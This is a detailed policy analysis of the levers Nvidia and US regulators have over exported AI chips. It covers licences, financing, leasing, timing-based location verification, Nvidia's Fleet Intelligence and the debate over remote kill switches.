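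Software licences give Nvidia some rights that its patents cannot. Nvidia licenses its software instead of selling it, and a licence can bind anyone who installs the program, including a second-hand buyer of the chip. In 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its consumer graphics drivers to forbid most uses in data centres. To enforce such a term, however, Nvidia has to find the user and take it to court, and a company that has smuggled chips into China is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Withholding paid software hurts customers that rely on Nvidia's server-management tools, but the largest AI developers can often write their own.

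None of these measures stops a chip that is already running. Remote disabling could, but Nvidia opposes it.

### When Nvidia lends its credit or rents chips back

Financing may be a stronger lever than support or software, because many neoclouds could not build their data centres without it. In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand the market for its chips. Nvidia's financing deals take several forms, which give it different degrees of control.

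In some deals, which Nvidia calls AI cloud agreements, a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting computing power from that company. These commitments totalled $36 billion on 26 July 2026. The cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to another customer at a better price. Nvidia's commitment then shrinks, and Nvidia receives a share of the revenue from the new customer if certain conditions are met.

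Nvidia can decide what runs on the chips while it rents them. Once a better-paying customer replaces it, Nvidia has no say unless the contract lets it approve that customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026 that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in the programme to rent only to customers it had approved. That would give Nvidia much of an owner's power to choose who rents the chips, although it is unclear whether Nvidia wanted this power for compliance or commercial reasons.

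The Journal reported that the attempt irritated some partners and raised fears inside Nvidia of an antitrust inquiry, and that Nvidia put some deals on hold. Nvidia denied pausing deals and said the business model was still in place and continued to evolve. It has not said publicly whether the approval condition still applies.

In other deals, Nvidia guarantees a customer's rent. The largest guarantee, from August 2026, covers up to $105 billion of lease and power payments by an affiliate of OpenAI at a data-centre campus in Ohio. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantee generally takes effect in nine phases as the leases begin, and Nvidia expects to complete the first phase in its 2029 financial year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, clarified that the guarantee does not apply if the project stalls before financing,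 land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

If Nvidia can demand exclusive use of its equipment in return for a guarantee, it could presumably also demand customer checks or safety tests, though it has disclosed no such condition. Such demands would be one way to influence an American developer whose domestic purchases need no export licence.

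Nvidia's bargaining power is greatest before it signs a guarantee. Afterwards, it has to pay if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and cutting off that customer could cause such a default. With $105 billion at risk, Nvidia has a strong reason to keep its customer in business.

Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases worth about $20 billion that it expects to pass on to other companies. It can choose who takes over each lease, but it will probably have less influence after the handover.

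Loans secured on the chips could give the lender a right to seize them. Nvidia has discussed such loans with insurers, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), which relays another Financial Times report. A lender could write the contract so that an export violation counts as a default, and it would want to know where the chips were, since smuggled collateral is worth nothing to it. However, the lender would hold the right to seize the chips, and it may know little about export controls.

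Ordinary trade credit gives Nvidia less leverage. Most customers have to pay soon after delivery. Nvidia sometimes gives financially strong customers between 90 days and a year to pay, but a buyer that has the chips and still owes the money has the stronger bargaining position. In July 2026, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, and five of them accounted for 70 per cent of it.

### Leasing chips instead of selling them

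Nvidia could keep more control by leasing its chips to the companies that run them. It would still own the chips, so its patent rights would not end. A customer that sold leased servers to a broker would generally be selling something it did not own, and Nvidia could demand them back from the broker. The lease could also allow inspections and forbid the customer from moving the servers without permission.

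But a customer still physically controls a leased server in its own building. If an operator in Johor refused to return 10,000 leased chips, Nvidia would have to go to a Malaysian court. If it recovered them six months after discovering the breach in the worked example, it would have withdrawn 25,000 chip-years, or 62.5 per cent of the total, compared with 75 per cent for a cloud provider. If the operator had already sent the chips to Shenzhen, Nvidia would probably recover none. A cloud provider has both the legal right to the chips and possession of them, and possession matters more in an emergency.

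Leasing would also delay Nvidia's income. The company now receives most of a chip's price soon after delivery. If it spread one quarter's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion evenly over a four-year lease, it would collect about $6.7 billion a quarter and bear the risk that the chips lost value in the meantime. It could avoid this by selling the chips to a separate leasing company, but that company would then hold the rights of an owner.

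Leasing chips instead of selling them could also create antitrust problems for Nvidia. IBM once refused to sell its business machines and only leased them, which helped it control the market. In 1956 it settled an American antitrust case by agreeing, among other things, to offer its machines for sale. If Nvidia leased every advanced chip, it would have similar power over AI developers, who might not trust it to use that power only against rule-breakers.

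### Landlords with no reason to evict

Renting out chips gives a cloud company the means to enforce a rule, but no reason or duty to do so, since its income comes from the customers it would have to cut off. Stan reports that many Chinese AI developers train their models on computing capacity they rent outside China. The cloud companies could have closed these accounts at any time, but the customers paid well and BIS's published advice had long suggested that the service was legal. Megaspeed, whose data centres appeared to serve customers in China, had the same power over its customers as any other cloud company.

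The 75 per cent in the worked example is therefore only what a company renting out chips could withdraw if it chose to. If the company does nothing, the figure is zero, the same as for a seller. A seller that refuses further orders from such a company may even do more than the company itself.

The government can impose the missing duty, as it has done with § 744.24 and with the customer checks it requires for some chip sales to China. An operator that wants to keep buying American chips has a reason to obey. The threat of losing future supply therefore also underlies much of the enforcement by landlords, since most of them bought their chips from Nvidia or a server maker.

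The legality of the earlier rentals is now disputed. Under BIS's old advice on cloud computing, a cloud company could argue that its Chinese tenant had received a service, not chips. But in November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. If a Malaysian company buys a chip to rent to a single Chinese client for the chip's whole working life, it is debatable which of them receives the chip, because the Malaysian company owns it but only the Chinese client uses it.

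After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were also unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS took a year to publish guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. A company that exported chips in the meantime could say that it had no fair warning.

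The November 2026 rule has not settled the argument, since Morrison Foerster considers the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) claims in it about past projects contestable. BIS says the rule is meant to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Cloud companies can reply that BIS would not have needed a new rule if the old ones had already covered their rentals. BIS could answer that some rentals broke the old rules because of their specific circumstances, for example if an exporter knew that the tenant would train models for military intelligence.

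The answer affects what companies may do now. If the exporter supplied the chips lawfully, the operator can continue an existing large service by getting a licence before the February deadline. If the export was unlawful, BIS could penalise the exporter, and a company that knows about the violation could be barred from repairing the chips. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the question.

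## How a chip's location can be checked from a distance

A cloud company knows where its chips are because it keeps them in its own data centre, but a chipmaker needs another way to locate the chips it has sold. Neither its staff nor BIS's inspectors can visit every buyer often. Location verification, meaning any method of confirming that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is, could let them check far more chips. In 2024, Brass and Aarne compared several methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They thought the most promising was timing how quickly a chip replies to a message.

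### Timing a chip's reply

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key inside the chip. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key, which produces a code that no other chip can produce, and sends the code back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
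4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance, and the signature prevents a different chip from answering. According to a design paper with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most AI chips cannot handle the whole exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the same server would relay the messages. That processor must not be able to sign for the AI chip, or its replies would prove only where the processor was.

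The conversion in the last step is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms). Because the message has to go out and come back, each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km. Suppose a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 3 ms:

200 km per ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 300 km

The chip is somewhere within 300 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. But it could easily be in Malaysia, across a narrow strait from Singapore, or on a nearby Indonesian island.

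A second landmark server can narrow this down. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip in 1 ms, the chip is within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur, so it is not in Singapore. With more servers, software can look for the position that best fits all the delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) credits this approach to the computer scientists Kohls and Diaz.

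Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light does in ordinary fibre. An investigator allowing for every kind of link would therefore count 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. The 3 ms reply would then put the chip within 450 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin.

### Why a slow network cannot make a distant chip look near

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, messages queue at busy points in the network, and the chip takes time to sign. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, puts the signing time at under 1 ms, or at least at a constant value. If the investigator knows that signing always takes at least 0.5 ms, the 3 ms reply leaves at most 2.5 ms for travel, and the limit falls from 300 km to 250 km.

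All these delays make the reply arrive later, which enlarges the area where the chip might be, but they cannot make a reply from Shenzhen arrive sooner than light could carry it.

| Reply time to Singapore | Greatest distance | Could the chip be in Malaysia? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | Yes | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Yes | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes |

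A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that really is in Singapore might take 30 ms to answer over a congested network. To avoid falsely accusing its owner, the unsigned design paper proposes that each server send a series of challenges, typically 20, and use only the fastest reply. The system would flag a chip only if the readings stayed suspicious over hours or days.

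An owner who deliberately delayed the chip's replies would gain little. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the check would probably then place the chip within a suspiciously large area, possibly the whole globe, which could itself prompt an investigation.

Internet traffic rarely moves as fast as the formula allows, so the strict limit is often much larger than it needs to be. Under the design paper's proposal, the landmark servers, whose positions are known, would first challenge each other to work out how far a signal normally gets in a given time. They would then set the limit so that about 95 per cent of their own measurements fell within it. This gives a smaller and more useful area, but the chip is no longer physically guaranteed to be inside it, because a chip with an unusually fast connection could be farther away than the limit.

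Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could use fast private connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The design paper considers this expensive and detectable by other checks. Such connections can beat normal network speed but not the physical maximum, so none could bring a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in 3 ms. BIS could reasonably use the smaller area, based on normal network speed, to decide where to send an inspector, and the strict limit, based on the physical maximum, if it had to prove its case in court.

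### What tests have shown, and what a system might cost

The best accuracy measurements come from research on ordinary computers. According to the design paper, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 computers. This median means at least half of the estimates were that close, but some may have been much farther off. Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

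The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip signal time. This accuracy would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres in Johor.

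A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on Taiwan's west coast could rule out that a chip is anywhere on the Chinese coast only if the chip's reply arrived in less than 1.3 ms. The design paper therefore recommends placing landmark servers more densely around Taiwan and South Korea.

Researchers have also tried the method on an AI chip, Nvidia's H100, using a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. It used servers from Google's cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a chipmaker might not need to build its own network. Neither account gives the error in kilometres. The test is good evidence that an H100 can answer signed challenges, but it provides little evidence of how accurately a full system would locate thousands of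 them.

Estimates of the cost go back to IAPS. It put the firmware development at under $1 million and assumed between 100 and 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

The larger network would cost $12.5 million a year, as much as 25 to 42 eight-chip servers if each server costs $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $125 per chip. Even if the true cost were ten times IAPS's estimate, it would be small for Nvidia.

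But Avellar and Grunewald repeat IAPS's figures, and Grunewald works there, so their estimate is not independent. The figures also cover only firmware and servers, and leave out the cost of testing the system against attack, helping customers adjust their firewalls and investigating chips that fail the check. Those investigations could easily cost more than the servers, because they would need people in many countries.

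Opinions differ more about how long the work would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but allows two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different levels of security, since a system that has to withstand a foreign government needs far more testing than one aimed at a dishonest reseller.

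### Satellites, addresses, visits and returns

Satellite positioning is a less reliable alternative inside a data centre, because the signals are weak and often fail to get through the walls, and people can fake them. Galileo, the European satellite system, now offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the design paper suggests using them near sensitive borders. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the signals would prove only the antenna's location. An investigator would still need to establish that the chips were attached to it.

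Using a reported address is even cheaper. The owner can declare where the chips are, or an investigator can look up the internet address they communicate from. Both can reveal discrepancies, but an owner can lie, and common software can disguise the internet address by routing traffic through another country. A timed reply does not depend on the owner's honesty in the same way.

Physical inspections can reveal things no signal can, such as whether a server is a replica, but they cost far more per chip. CSET found timed replies more cost-effective, though it concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective and also suggest combining them, with timed replies as a constant first check and inspections where something looks wrong. They would place live video tours between the two, with an auditor telling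 the data centre's staff where to point the camera. They rate these tours as less effective because the staff could stage what the auditor sees or replace the picture with an AI-generated one.

They also propose asking for chips back. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had secretly moved 10 per cent of its chips, a request for 30 of them would very probably find at least one missing:

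1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The burden on an honest owner would be modest. Data centres already replace chips that fail. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. BIS could also lend a substitute while it examined the original. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip, and BIS would need a reliable register of who owned which chips, which it doesn't have.

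### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software to help data centres keep their chips running efficiently. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relayed a Reuters report that the software could also help enforce export rules, because it could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

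Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 at no charge. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia (2026), it monitors each chip's power use, temperature, speed, memory, errors and how hard the chip is working, along with the server's processors, disks, network traffic and driver software. The agent can read these data but cannot change the chip's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends.

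These data alone would be weak evidence for an export inspector, because they come from software on a machine the customer controls, and a dishonest customer could invent them. Nvidia therefore adds attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the state of its software. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements from the chip, and the chip signs them with a key that Nvidia can recognise as genuine. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. It repeats the check daily or whenever the customer asks.

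Attestation would have helped in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors say auditors counted non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. A replica with the right serial number on its label cannot produce the right signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then run attestation on a powered-on chip. The buyer could have replied that its servers were still waiting for a data centre, but it would have had to explain why none of the 2,107 could be switched on.

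Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but its attestation works only on the last two. That excludes the H100 and H200, Hopper chips that data centres still use in large numbers. The H100 prototype relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity, so the restriction seems to come from the service, not the hardware.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes a location. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer sorts its machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, state or country. A new machine has no zone until the customer assigns one, so the zone is a reported address that could be false. Neither the guide nor Nvidia's launch announcement describes the timing method that Reuters reported. Nvidia may have added it without documenting it publicly, or may offer it separately. BIS should find out which before it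 relies on the results, because a signed identity with an unverified address proves that a chip is real but not where it is.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia began to make the service a condition of doing business. In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites.

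According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, did not say which chips it covers, and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. It is also unclear whether BIS would see the data only during an audit. If the requirement applies only to new orders, chips that neoclouds have already bought may stay outside the system for years.

Companies that want more chips have good reason to accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval. He was more worried that the new export rules would slow down honest buyers who had already passed their checks.

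Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, 100,000 chips would cost between $3.75 billion and $6.25 billion, roughly 3 to 6 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the three months to October 2026. They are an even smaller share of all the data-centre chips in use. Nvidia has not said how many of the covered chips can attest or how many are outside the United States.

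Whom the requirement covers also depends on how Nvidia classifies its customers. It would clearly have covered Megaspeed, but it might not cover a reseller or a front company that claims to be buying servers for its own use. Those buyers are at least as likely to send chips to China as a neocloud is, since a neocloud can earn money from Chinese clients without moving any chips.

AMD does not appear to have announced an equivalent. It offers software that monitors the temperature, power use and errors of its accelerators, and its server processors can attest to the protected programs they run. But a signature from a server's main processor shows nothing about the server's accelerators, which someone may have removed. Avellar and Grunewald expect that AMD, like Nvidia, could write the firmware and run the landmark servers itself.

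### Stolen keys and silent chips

The timing method works only if nobody can copy the chip's key. Anyone with the key could leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the challenges while the real chip worked in China. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the silicon itself, and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one. That should deter someone who wants to resell a few hundred chips, but perhaps not a government that wants 50,000.

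In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose a replacement for keys that relies on tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. They note that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. In their method, a test program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip. The chipmaker would record this fingerprint before the sale. Afterwards, a server could have the chip repeat the test with a new starting number, so that old answers could not be reused.

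Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 chips. They ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the chipmaker's records and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the chip correctly 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs.

The result is promising, but 24 chips are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that a real system would have to tell apart. Tee and Happel also have yet to show that a fingerprint survives transport, ageing and changes in temperature. Timing is perhaps the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and they acknowledge that any variation in that time could hide a longer journey. If it varied by just 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be:

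2,900 ms × 1 per cent = 29 ms

29 ms × 100 km per ms = 2,900 km

That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The test could identify a chip today, but it would need to be far more consistent or far shorter to also help locate one.

Keeping a chip from replying is easier for a smuggler than copying its key. A server that is still in its box cannot answer a challenge, and neither can one behind a firewall that blocks outside messages. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method cannot locate chips until someone installs them and connects them to a network, so it would miss diversion during shipping and storage. This is a serious gap, because in several of the American cases the servers allegedly went to China before anyone installed them at the declared destination.

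Chips that don't reply can still be informative if the investigator knows which chips should. Suppose an operator in Johor has registered 10,000 installed chips, and 9,600 of them reply quickly to a nearby server. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, about 45 would fail in a year, so failures are unlikely to explain all 400 missing replies. Those chips may be in storage, behind a faulty network connection, or in China. An inspector can ask to see only those 400, which is a much better use of a visit than counting servers at random.

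Without a register of chips, an investigator cannot tell a missing chip from one that nobody has installed yet. The register would need to include resales, repairs and scrapped chips, and many of the people who would have to report them are outside the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

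Even a perfect location check, like a visit, cannot show who is using a chip. BIS therefore still has to rely on the operator's customer records to enforce the November 2026 rule on large rentals to Chinese companies.

Supporters of the timing method see an advantage in how little it reveals. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not show what a customer was doing with a chip, or even the chip's exact location. That should make the method easier for honest customers to accept, but it also means the method cannot help enforce rules about how developers train or test their models.

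Fleet Intelligence collects more data, including power use, network traffic and how heavily each chip is used. This is similar to what a cloud company sees, so Nvidia could learn things about its customers' work that a seller normally cannot, such as that one of them is probably training a large model. But Nvidia could not identify the client behind the account from these records.

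## Remote disabling, and Nvidia's opposition to it and to mandatory tracking

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Remote disabling would let someone stop or slow a chip after its sale by sending it a command or withholding a licence it needs. Critics call this a kill switch. Nvidia says that its chips don't have kill switches and shouldn't have them. As far as its published statements show, Nvidia has also never endorsed a law requiring tracking.

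A chip that can be disabled remotely could be designed to run until it receives a stop command, or to stop unless somebody renews its licence. A fair judgement of Nvidia's objections depends on which design a government would choose.

### A command to stop

A stop command relies on a pair of keys. The key-holder keeps a private key for signing messages, and the chipmaker builds a matching public key into the chip for checking the signatures. Stopping a chip would take four steps:

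1. The key-holder writes a message that names the chip, adds a number it has never used before, and signs it.
2. The message travels over the internet to the server that contains the chip.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature, the name and the number, so that nobody can forge a message or reuse an old one.
4. The firmware refuses new work or runs the chip at a small fraction of its speed.

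Nvidia would be the obvious holder of the signing key, since its data-centre chips already check that Nvidia has signed their firmware. A government might insist on holding the key itself. Engineers could also split the power to sign, so that a command would work only if both Nvidia and BIS approved it.

The chip keeps running if the network fails, if Nvidia loses the key, or if Nvidia goes out of business. This helps honest operators, but it also means a smuggler can keep a chip running by blocking the shutdown command. A cluster can train a model with no outside connection, because its chips mainly exchange data with each other. A stolen key would be much more dangerous than a lost one, because the thief could order every connected chip to stop, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong.

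In the earlier example of 10,000 chips and a breach discovered after one year, a stop command would let the seller cut off the remaining 75 per cent of the computing power if it reached the chips. Without such a command, or if the operator had disconnected the chips, the seller could cut off none of it. The command would therefore work best against a data centre that keeps its chips in a permitted country but rents them to prohibited clients, because a cloud business has to stay online to serve its clients.

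### A licence that runs out

In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once worked as a particle physicist, planned a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking chips. The bill would also keep chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

In such a system, the key-holder signs a small file that lets a particular chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. The firmware checks the file and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Researchers often call this offline licensing, because the owner can download the file on another computer and transfer it to a chip that has no internet connection.

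The allowance is hard to measure by date, because a chip cannot reliably determine the date if its owner controls the power supply and the network. The security specialist James Petrie therefore proposed in 2024 that the chip count the work it does. The count must be stored in memory that the owner cannot reset, or the owner could restore an old count and reuse the licence.

In this design, a chip whose owner cannot get a new licence works until its allowance runs out and then stops, even if the network or the key-holder is at fault. Nvidia would have to keep issuing licences for as long as anyone used the chips, perhaps long after it had stopped selling that model. A stolen key would do less immediate harm than in the other design, because no data centre would shut down. But the thief could issue licences for smuggled chips, which would make the system useless for enforcement.

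How well the system survived an outage would depend on how early owners could renew. Suppose 100,000 chips have 90-day licences that expire on different days, and each chip renews on its last day:

100,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 1,100 chips stopped by each day of outage

A ten-day outage would stop about 11,000 chips. If each chip renewed 30 days early, the same outage would stop none.

Early renewal would cost the seller a little leverage. With last-day renewal, the chips in the worked example would have an average of 45 days left on their licences when the seller discovered the breach:

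10,000 × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,230 chip-years that the customer can still use

(30,000 − 1,230) ÷ 40,000 ≈ 72 per cent withdrawn

If the chips renewed 30 days early and added 90 days each time, they would have 75 days left on average, and the seller could withdraw about 70 per cent. That is still close to a cloud provider's 75 per cent, and it would apply to chips behind a firewall in Shenzhen as well as to chips online in Johor. The key-holder could also require proof of location before each renewal. A chip that never replied would stop working, so owners would have a strong reason to answer.

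Nvidia already uses a milder control than remote disabling in its commercial software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines. The software borrows a licence from a server for a limited period, and users lose performance if it cannot renew. Customers can use the chip without that software, but they could not avoid a licence check in the firmware unless they found a flaw in it.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

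Nvidia set out its position in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles as well as in AI data centres, and Nvidia argues that a hidden way to disable them would put all of these at risk.

Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch would make chips less secure. Engineers protect important systems with several layers so that one mistake does not bring everything down, but a kill switch would be a single point of failure. Nvidia argues that hostile actors would look for a way to use it, and that a control wired into a chip would be a permanent flaw that its owner could not remove. The company also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that could let one program read another's data. Governments and companies worked together to fix those flaws,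 and on Nvidia's view it would be perverse for a government to order companies to create the kind of weakness they normally have to repair.

Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely, because owners choose to use those features and control them. It says a kill switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for a buyer's parking brake. It also says such controls would damage trust in American technology and so harm the country's economic and security interests.

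The worry about attackers is well founded, as Nvidia's own history shows. In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the company and leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. These were not the keys that protect the firmware in Nvidia's chips, but the leak shows that even a skilled company can lose control of its signing keys.

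However, Nvidia already has to guard a key of this kind. Someone who stole its firmware key could write firmware that made the chips useless, but they would still have to get it onto each machine, and many operators test updates before installing them. A stop command would come with its own means of delivery, so it would add a real danger beyond the existing one.

Engineers could reduce the danger but not remove it. They could require two organisations to sign each command, or have the chip warn its owner 14 days before it stops, which would leave time to cancel a mistake. In the worked example, the seller would lose about 380 chip-years to the delay, or 1 per cent of the total. But every safeguard adds code that may have its own flaws.

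Other parts of the post are less persuasive. Most of the devices it lists contain chips far below the performance covered by export rules for AI data centres, so a mandate limited to advanced AI chips would not affect them. A hospital that rents computing power from a data centre could still suffer if the data centre's chips stopped working. Nvidia also aims much of its criticism at controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a government could publish the rules for a kill switch and require sellers to tell buyers about it, although buyers might still have no real choice.

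Cars like the one in Nvidia's analogy exist. Some American lenders fit cars with devices that prevent the engine from starting when a borrower misses payments. The lenders have found these devices useful, but some drivers have complained of being stranded, so the example supports both sides.

Nvidia has itself restricted what buyers can do with their chips when it had a commercial reason. In February 2021, it launched a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when its software detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because Nvidia wanted more of the cards to go to gamers. A month later, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The restriction was not a kill switch, since Nvidia had announced it and could not use it to shut a card down. But it weakens any claim that a chipmaker should never limit how lawful buyers use their own hardware, and its accidental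 removal shows that such limits can fail.

### What the Clipper chip does and does not prove

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen in when they had legal authority. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent data that investigators could use to identify it, obtain both halves of its key and decrypt the conversation.

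In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that he could defeat this arrangement. The receiving chip confirmed that the block was genuine by means of a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed. With the device Blaze tested, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 38 ms ≈ 42 minutes on average

The user's call was then strongly encrypted, and investigators could not decrypt it. Few people outside government wanted the chip anyway, and officials abandoned it within a few years.

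NVIDIA writes that flaws in the Clipper system could have let malicious parties tamper with it, and that the mere existence of a back door undermined users' confidence. The point about confidence applies well to a kill switch, because in both cases the buyer has to trust a distant key-holder not to lose or misuse the key. Foreign buyers had particular reason to avoid a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt.

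Blaze's discovery is a weaker precedent for Nvidia's warning about attackers. It let a device's owner keep the benefits of the encryption while escaping the government's control, but it did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. Applied to AI chips, it suggests that smugglers might defeat a kill switch, which is a reason to doubt that the switch would work but doesn't show that it would endanger hospitals.

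Remote disabling also differs from Clipper in that a stop command need not reveal any data, whereas a Clipper key exposed private conversations. People who disliked Clipper could use free encryption software instead. A buyer of 10,000 AI accelerators has fewer alternatives, at least until Chinese suppliers can offer enough comparable chips.

### China's complaint about the H20

The post also answered an accusation from Beijing. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips and said American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that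 one existed.

Nvidia thus had to tell Washington that kill switches would be dangerous while assuring Beijing that its chips had none. China also had its own reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted companies to buy domestic chips such as Huawei's. Even so, the summons shows how easily foreign buyers become suspicious. No American law required tracking at the time, but the proposals alone were enough to prompt an official complaint.

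Buyers in Europe or the Gulf might worry that if their data centres needed a new licence every 90 days, an American government could threaten to withhold it during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Some would accept slower chips from Huawei to avoid that risk, and American checks would then no longer cover them at all.

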